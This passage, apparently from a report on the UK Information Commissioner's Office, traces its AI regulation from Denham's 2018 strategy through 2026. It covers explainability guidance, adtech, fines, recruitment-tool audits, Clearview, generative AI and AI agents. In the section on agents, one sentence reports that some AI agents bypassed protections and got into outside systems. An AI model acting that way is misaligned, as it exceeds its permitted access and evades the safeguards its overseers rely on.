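Denham had ruled out opaque algorithms for sensitive decisions about people's lives, but nearly all the jurors preferred one for such decisions in hospitals. However, the organisers had designed the exercise so that jurors had to choose between accuracy and explanation. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute acknowledged that some experts consider this a false choice, and that they had left out information about how robust the systems were. The jurors' preference also does not show that using such a system would be lawful.

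The project also held three discussions with people from industry in March 2019, which supported Denham's position better. Senior executives said that some organisations blamed technical difficulty for not explaining their systems when the real obstacle was cost.

The final guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, appeared in May 2020. Because the juries had shown how much context matters, it describes six kinds of explanation for organisations to choose from: the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, what data went into it, and what the organisation did about fairness, safety and wider impact. A hospital could therefore tell a stroke patient how doctors had tested the system without explaining its calculations. The guidance covers decisions "delivered or assisted by AI" (ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, 2020), which goes further than the law. The ICO confirmed later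 that year that the right to meaningful information about the logic involved covered only the solely automated decisions that fall under Article 22.

### The sandbox and the regulators' forums

Denham had said in April 2018 that the sandbox would focus on AI. It was useful to some AI developers, but AI was not its focus. When it opened in 2019, 64 organisations applied and the ICO accepted ten. AI was central to a few of their projects. The identity-checking company Onfido wanted to reduce bias in its facial recognition, and Heathrow Airport wanted to use the technology to move passengers through its terminals. Other projects dealt with consent to take part in clinical trials, student wellbeing and parental consent for children online. The ICO chose children's privacy and data sharing as the themes for the next round, in 2020.

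The ICO brought other regulators together in a working group on AI, as Denham had told MPs it would. In July 2020 it also founded the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum with Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority, and the Financial Conduct Authority became a full member in April 2021. The forum's first annual plan included joint work on algorithms. The forum was close to what Denham had proposed in place of an AI regulator, although it had no powers of its own and covered digital markets in general. Her idea of certifying AI systems made less progress. The first certification schemes the ICO approved, in August 2021, covered the disposal of IT equipment, age checks and children's online services.

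### Tracking and the advertising auctions

The main product of the priority on web and cross-device tracking was the ICO's *Update report into adtech and real time bidding* (2019). Real-time bidding is an automated auction of advertising space held while a web page loads. The website sends out information about the visitor, and advertisers bid to show them an advert. The information can include the visitor's location, the sites they have visited and the illnesses they have looked up. Hundreds of organisations may see the data from a single visit.

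The ICO said the report came partly from research under the Technology Strategy and partly from complaints, including one from the academic Michael Veale, Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group and Johnny Ryan, then at the browser company Brave. The report found that the industry was using sensitive data without the explicit consent the law required, and relying on contracts to control what happened to the data afterwards. Many companies seemed not to have carried out a DPIA. In a survey of 2,300 people, 63% accepted advertising in exchange for free content, but only 36% still did after learning how the auctions worked.

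The ICO wrote, "We do not think these issues will be addressed without intervention", but gave the industry six months to improve before another review. IAB UK, the advertising trade body, called its dealings with the regulator in those months "constructive". In January 2020 the ICO welcomed promises of reform from IAB UK and Google. Campaigners objected that the ICO had found unlawful conduct on a vast scale and was accepting small changes from the companies responsible. In May the ICO paused the investigation, saying it did not want to put undue pressure on any industry during the pandemic, and resumed it in January 2021. During the pause it closed the original complaint and told its critics that its wider work on the industry would continue.

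The ICO had good reasons to be cautious in 2019, because the market was complicated and small publishers depended on the income. Those reasons were much weaker by November 2021. Denham published an opinion that month on what she expected of future advertising technology, but she still had not fined anyone over the auctions or ordered them to stop.

### Cyber security and the use of fines

The ICO used its new powers most visibly in cyber security. In July 2019 it announced that it intended to fine British Airways £183.4 million and the hotel group Marriott £99.2 million. Attackers had taken the data of more than 400,000 of the airline's customers and staff, while the breach at Marriott involved about 339 million guest records worldwide. In October 2020 the ICO set the final fines at £20 million and £18.4 million, reductions of 89% and 81%.

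The pandemic accounted for only £4 million of the reduction in each case. Before any discounts, the ICO had lowered the fines to £30 million for British Airways and £28 million for Marriott, after both companies contested its proposals. British Airways had objected to the ICO's use of an unpublished draft procedure that tied fines to turnover. The final fines were still around 40 times the old maximum, and the ICO published detailed decisions that showed other companies which security failings it considered unlawful.

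The law is easier to enforce after a cyber-attack than after a bad automated decision. A company has to report a serious breach, and investigators can compare its defences with established standards. But a qualified applicant rejected by a CV filter may never find out that software was involved. Because the regulator can't rely on people to report this kind of harm, it has reason to carry out audits as well as publish guidance on AI.

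The ICO does not appear to have published the findings of any audit under its AI framework before Denham left. The closest it came was her June 2021 opinion on live facial recognition in public places. She reported that none of the organisations in the ICO's completed investigations could fully justify using the technology, and that none of the systems that went live had fully complied with the law. The day before her term ended, the ICO provisionally decided to fine the facial recognition company Clearview AI.

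## The ICO's AI work after Denham, 2022 to 2026

John Edwards succeeded Denham in January 2022 and kept most of her positions on AI. The ICO set them out that December in *The Information Commissioner Office's response to the House of Commons*, its evidence to a Science and Technology Committee inquiry into AI governance. The ICO called AI "a strategic priority" and listed its existing work, all of it begun under Denham: the AI guidance, the risk toolkit, the guidance on explaining decisions and the sandbox. Like her, the ICO advised MPs against creating more bodies to oversee AI, and said most of the AI cases it had seen raised questions about how to interpret the law rather than revealing gaps in it.

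The ICO had an obvious interest in opposing a rival regulator, but it could now point to a working alternative. It belonged to the regulators' forum and chaired a separate group on AI with 27 member authorities. It also admitted that the law was weak in one respect, because Article 22 covered only decisions that were solely automated. Many decisions with serious effects on people were partly automated, with software making a recommendation and a person approving it. The ICO had asked the government to extend the safeguards to these.

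### Fellowships and horizon scanning

The ICO told MPs that it had "recently established a series" of postdoctoral fellowships, whereas the 2018 strategy had promised only one fellow. One subject was "dark patterns", designs that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as agreeing to share more data. Another was attacks that extract personal data from trained models, which Binns and Paterson had written about in 2019.

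The ICO credits its annual Tech Horizons reports to ICO25, the corporate plan that Edwards introduced in 2022, which committed the office to publishing its views on emerging technologies. The three editions up to 2025 cover 16 technologies, including quantum computing, drones and central bank digital currencies. Only a few, such as personalised AI and synthetic media, are mainly about AI. The first edition dealt with consumer health technology, connected devices, immersive technology and decentralised finance, but not generative AI, which soon took up much of the ICO's time. A second series of longer reports, Tech Futures, began with biometrics in 2022 and covered AI agents in January 2026.

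### The audits of recruitment tools

In its evidence the ICO also promised to revise the fairness section of its AI guidance to help organisations deal with discrimination by AI systems. It published the revision in March 2023, adding material on how unfairness can enter at each stage of a system's life, starting with the choice of problem to solve.

That August the ICO began auditing companies that develop or provide AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job applicants. It finished in May 2024 and published the results in November. The ICO made 296 recommendations and issued 42 advisory notes, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Audit of AI Recruitment Tools*. Tech Monitor reported that the companies accepted 97% of the recommendations in full, and the ICO (2024) said they had at least partly accepted the rest.

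Some of the tools guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names, as BCLP's *AI Tools in Recruitment* (2024) reports, and some let recruiters filter people by protected characteristics. Others combined candidates' details with data taken from social media and job networking sites, often without the candidates' knowledge. The auditors also found too little testing for accuracy and bias. Many of the problems they found, though, were in ordinary data protection work that the companies had neglected. Doyle Clayton's *Recruiting the right AI* reports that the largest group of recommendations concerned the companies' general management of privacy, closely followed by DPIAs and risk management.

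The 2018 strategy contributed more to these audits than to anything else the ICO did on AI after Denham. The GDPR supplied the legal duties, and higher fee income helped to pay for a bigger office, but the ICO developed its audit method through the fellowship that the strategy created. Inside Privacy's *ICO Audit on AI Recruitment Tools* points out that the audits left out generative AI and tools that process biometric data, and that they were consensual. A company could therefore presumably have declined an audit if it had something to hide.

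The ICO then turned to the employers who use such tools. It spoke to more than 30 of them between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions" without recognising it (quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*). These employers might therefore not be offering the safeguards the law requires. The ICO had warned against token human review in its 2020 guidance, but nearly six years later many employers had either not read the warning or not acted on it. The ICO also wrote to 16 organisations, according to its *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), and told employers to test regularly for bias, with monthly reviews.

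### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a facial recognition database. In May 2022 the ICO fined the company about £7.5 million, down from a provisional figure of more than £17 million, and ordered it to delete UK residents' data.

Clearview appealed. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction, because the company's customers were foreign law enforcement and government bodies, whose activities fell outside the GDPR. The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025 and sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide the rest of the appeal. Paul Arnold, the ICO's chief executive, was probably referring to the Upper Tribunal's ruling when he wrote in the *Temporary Acting Accounting Officer's foreword* to the ICO's last annual report that companies monitoring UK residents could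 not escape UK data protection law.

The ruling matters for other AI companies because many of the largest are also based abroad. But it came more than three years after the fine and did not decide whether Clearview had broken the law. The 2018 strategy contributed little here, since the ICO's jurisdiction over foreign companies came from the GDPR.

### Generative AI

Once chatbots, which the ICO had not been planning for in March 2018, were in wide use, it had to work out how data protection law applied to models trained on enormous amounts of text and images from the web, including personal data about people who had never used the models. In 2024 it consulted on five questions: the lawful basis for collecting this data, how precisely developers must define their purposes, how accurate a model's output has to be, how people can exercise their rights, and who is responsible when one company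 builds a model and another uses it.

In its response that December, the ICO said that legitimate interests was the only lawful basis realistically available for training on data scraped from the web. A developer relying on it would have to show that it needed scraped data rather than data from another source, and would have to tell people much more about what it was doing. The 2020 guidance applied the same test to an employer's CV filter, but the test is much harder to pass when the processing affects millions of people who have no relationship with the developer.

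The ICO also dealt with companies directly. In *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026), it takes credit for changes to generative AI products at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, including pauses in the use of personal data until the companies could meet their legal obligations.

### The AI and biometrics strategy of 2025

In June 2025 the ICO published a new strategy, the ICO's *Preventing harm, promoting trust*. Edwards said the focus on AI and biometrics was not new, and mentioned earlier action over biometric systems for school lunch payments and staff attendance, according to Biometric Update's *New AI and biometrics strategy launched by UK ICO*. The two strategies differ considerably all the same:

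| | Technology Strategy, 2018 | AI and biometrics strategy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Cyber security; AI, big data and machine learning; web and cross-device tracking | Generative AI models; automated decisions in recruitment and public services; police facial recognition |
| Main commitments | Recruit and train experts, support research, write guidance, open a sandbox | Write a statutory code of practice, scrutinise model developers and employers, audit police forces |
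| Deadlines | Annual reviews, with action plans that apparently never appeared | A plan of action for 2025/26, with a consultation on automated decisions due by autumn 2025 |
| Public reporting | No sign of an annual update | Progress report in March 2026 |

In 2018 the ICO was mainly trying to become competent to regulate technology. By 2025 it largely assumed it had that competence and chose particular uses of AI to examine. This made the ICO easier to hold to account, because outsiders could see when it was late. For example, it opened the consultation on automated decisions on 31 March 2026, months after the deadline. Its work on facial recognition went better. By March 2026 it had published summaries of its audits of four police forces (South Wales, Gwent, Essex and Leicestershire), was auditing a fifth and had arranged to audit a sixth, according to the ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy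 update* (2026).

The ICO justified its choices largely by citing public opinion. The share of people worried about AI being used to decide welfare eligibility had risen from 44% in 2022/23 to 59% in 2024/25. The ICO also reported that only 8% of UK organisations said they used AI decision-making tools on personal data in 2024. That figure may well be too low, because many employers later turned out not to recognise their own automated decisions.

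### What the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed

The ICO says the law on automated decisions has moved from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. Before the Act, an employer that let a CV filter reject applicants without human involvement had to meet one of the three exceptions in Article 22. Since 5 February 2026 it has generally been able to rely on other grounds, such as its legitimate interests, as long as it gives applicants safeguards similar to the old ones. Stricter rules still apply to special category data, such as information about health or religion.

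The ICO had supported this change in 2022, but it also wanted the safeguards extended, and they still apply only to decisions with no meaningful human involvement. People can now face automated decisions in more situations, and their protection depends more on finding out about a decision and objecting to it. In 2017 the ICO had doubted that many people could do this without an expert's help.

The Act also raised the maximum fine under the rules on electronic marketing and cookies from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of global turnover. The regulator can now impose much larger fines for unlawful online tracking, the third of Denham's priorities, though it had not used the higher limit by the time of the last annual report.

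Finally, the Act transferred the Commissioner's powers to a board. Edwards had already left by then. *UK's top data and AI regulator quits in a historic first* (Stan, 2026) reports that he resigned in June 2026 after admitting to "inappropriate" humour. When the Information Commission replaced the ICO in September, it had seven non-executive members and Arnold as interim chief executive, but no permanent chair, so the regulator has been writing its most important AI document under temporary leadership. The government was still recruiting a chair when DCMS launched an independent review of the organisation's culture and governance in late November. The review is due to report in early 2027 (DCMS's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026)).

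### The code of practice

That document is the statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The Act allows ministers to require codes from the regulator, and regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require this one. The code must cover children's data, but ministers left the definition of AI to the regulator. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising correspondence with a parliamentary committee, describes the code as authoritative but non-binding guidance on existing duties. Whittaker therefore goes too far in *ICO set outs its plan for safe AI innovation* by expecting it to set "binding" expectations. The code will still carry more weight than the 2020 guidance, because the regulator takes a statutory code into account when it enforces the law.

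In October 2026 the ICO was still gathering evidence for the code. The code will probably draw on the guidance from Denham's time, but it exists because of government policy. The ICO had promised ministers a single set of rules for AI as part of its commitments on economic growth. In January 2026 ministers wrote to 19 regulators asking for plans to support safe AI innovation (DSIT and DBT, *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*). The ICO (2026) replied in May with a programme that included the code, guidance on AI agents and another AI strategy. The government is also putting money into Denham's sandbox, which the ICO has invited developers of agents to use.

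### AI agents and the model developers

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks, such as buying goods for someone, with little supervision. They make some familiar legal questions much harder. An agent arranging a holiday might look through its user's emails, infer a health condition and pass details to several companies, and it may be unclear which business is responsible. On 8 October the regulator, still publishing under the ICO's name, issued a 37-page call for evidence on these problems, with replies due by 20 November. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, lists its six themes: security; transparency; accountability; automated decisions; fairness and purpose limitation; and lawful processing. The ICO was building on four pieces of guidance, including the two from 2020. It was also preparing a report on agents in online advertising, where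 two of the 2018 priorities now overlap.

The ICO had also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute about recent tests and uses of AI agents, after reports that some agents had bypassed protections and got into outside systems. Richard Nevinson, the director of technology regulation, said an agent's autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance".

On the same day, the ICO announced the first results of its supervision of companies that develop large general-purpose models. It had chosen 11 of these companies in 2025, based on the risk of non-compliance, their UK market share and their use of higher-risk training data. Ten had made or promised changes: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The changes included clearer information for the public, better ways to exercise data rights and tougher checks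 on safeguards, according to Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*.

The eleventh was Elon Musk's company xAI. The ICO suspended its supervision of xAI after opening formal investigations into it and the company behind the social network X. The investigations concern the Grok chatbot. In January 2026, users discovered that Grok could turn ordinary photographs into sexualised images of real people. The ICO is examining how the companies used personal data and whether they had adequate safeguards. Poireault (2026) reported in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* that both investigations were still open in October.

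### Does the ICO enforce the law on AI?

Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues note in *The ICO at a turning point* that people often describe the ICO as "lacking teeth". On AI, the ICO's own findings best support this view. The regulator says that current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with the law, yet it has accepted promises from ten of them and taken the problem to the government. It found that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions without knowing it, and responded with letters and draft guidance. It treated the advertising auctions in much the same way after 2019. A company that expects a letter first has little reason to spend money on compliance before the letter arrives.

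The ICO issued eight fines under the UK GDPR in 2025/26, worth £32.4 million in total. Of the six that Bishop and colleagues name, four were for poor data security, two concerned children's data, and none was for an unfair automated decision. The ICO also received 76,743 data protection complaints that year, almost double the previous total, and dealt with only 27.4% within 90 days. A rejected job applicant who did suspect an algorithm and complained would probably have found another job, or given up, before hearing back.

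The ICO responds that it aims to change behaviour and prevent harm, and that the number of fines is a poor measure of its success. It can point to the recruitment audits, after which companies agreed to nearly 300 specific changes, probably sooner than litigation would have forced them to. The Clearview case shows how long a contested fine can take. The ICO also says it will intervene where organisations "expose people to avoidable harm or proceed without adequate safeguards".

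This is a good defence of the audits, because the auditors had inspected the tools and knew what to ask for. It is less convincing for the model developers, because the ICO is still monitoring their promises and has not penalised any of them for breaking one. The Grok investigations are a better test of the ICO's willingness to use its formal powers, since the alleged harm is serious and the ICO has already stopped relying on cooperation alone.
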